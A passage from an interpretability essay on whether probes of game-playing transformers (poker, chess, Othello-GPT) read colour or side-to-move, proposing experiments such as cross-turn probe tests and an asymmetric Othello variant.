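In poker, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes looks much like the one Li and colleagues found in 2022. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-sized network on more than two million computer-generated poker hands and probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as "pair" or "two pair". The linear probe was about 80% accurate and the nonlinear one about 98%.

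A hand contains a pair if two of its cards have the same value, so checking for one requires combining information about separate cards. If the activations list the cards, a probe with a hidden layer can make the comparison itself. The obvious new labels, such as "holds a king" or "holds a seven", would probably let a linear probe succeed, but they would be uninformative because the network's input already contains the cards.

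The side label is different because it still contains the result of every capture. In poker, a probe that reads only the cards must do most of the computation needed to find the hand's rank. Kamel and colleagues also find that probes do best in the early layers, which fits the idea that the probes are reading the cards and working out the rank themselves. Running the same nonlinear probe on an untrained network would help test this.

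### Chess and whose turn the probe sees

Chess would be a better test of side because its pawns break the simple colour-exchange symmetry of Othello. To get an equivalent position, one has to swap the colours, change the player to move, and reflect the board so that the first rank becomes the eighth. Write R for this reflection, B for the colours and kinds of the pieces, and −B for the same pieces with their colours exchanged. The legal moves then satisfy

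L(B, p) = R L(−R B, −p)

"Mine" and "theirs" on fixed squares therefore no longer determine the legal moves. A pawn of mine on e4 attacks d5 and f5 if I am white, but d3 and f3 if I am black. Rooks, knights and bishops move the same way for both colours. A network could store pieces by colour, as "mine" or "theirs", or as "mine" or "theirs" on a board that is rotated for black. It could also use one code for pawns and another for the other pieces.

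Training a linear colour probe only on white's turns and testing it on black's turns could distinguish these possibilities:

| What the network stores | What makes the probe work on black's turns |
|---|---|
| Colour | no change |
| Side, on fixed squares | exchanging "white" and "black" |
| Side, on a reflected board | exchanging the colours and reading each square from its mirror image |

A probe trained and tested only on white's turns would work in all three cases. This mistake is easy to make with chess because standard notation puts a number before each of white's moves, so activations read at those numbers all come from positions with white to move.

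Kamel and colleagues credit Karvonen's 2024 work with extending the Othello findings to chess, and Brodjian and colleagues cite it for edits that produce moves legal on the changed board. In their summaries, neither group says whether the labels were colours or sides, or whose turns the probes covered, so these successes can't count as evidence for or against coding by side. Scoring pawns separately from other pieces would also be worthwhile, since the two codes' advantages differ most for pawns.

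A version of Othello with different rules for each player could test the same thing with fewer complications. For example, black could capture in every direction but white only along rows and columns. The variants in *MetaOthello* and those of Brodjian and colleagues all treat the two players alike, so the side board always determines the legal moves. If Othello-GPT stores side mainly because this lets it use one rule for both players, a network trained on the asymmetric game should rely more on colour. If Othello-GPT stores side because this makes boards easier to copy and update from one move to the next, the new network should still store side and use the turn later to choose between the two players' rules.
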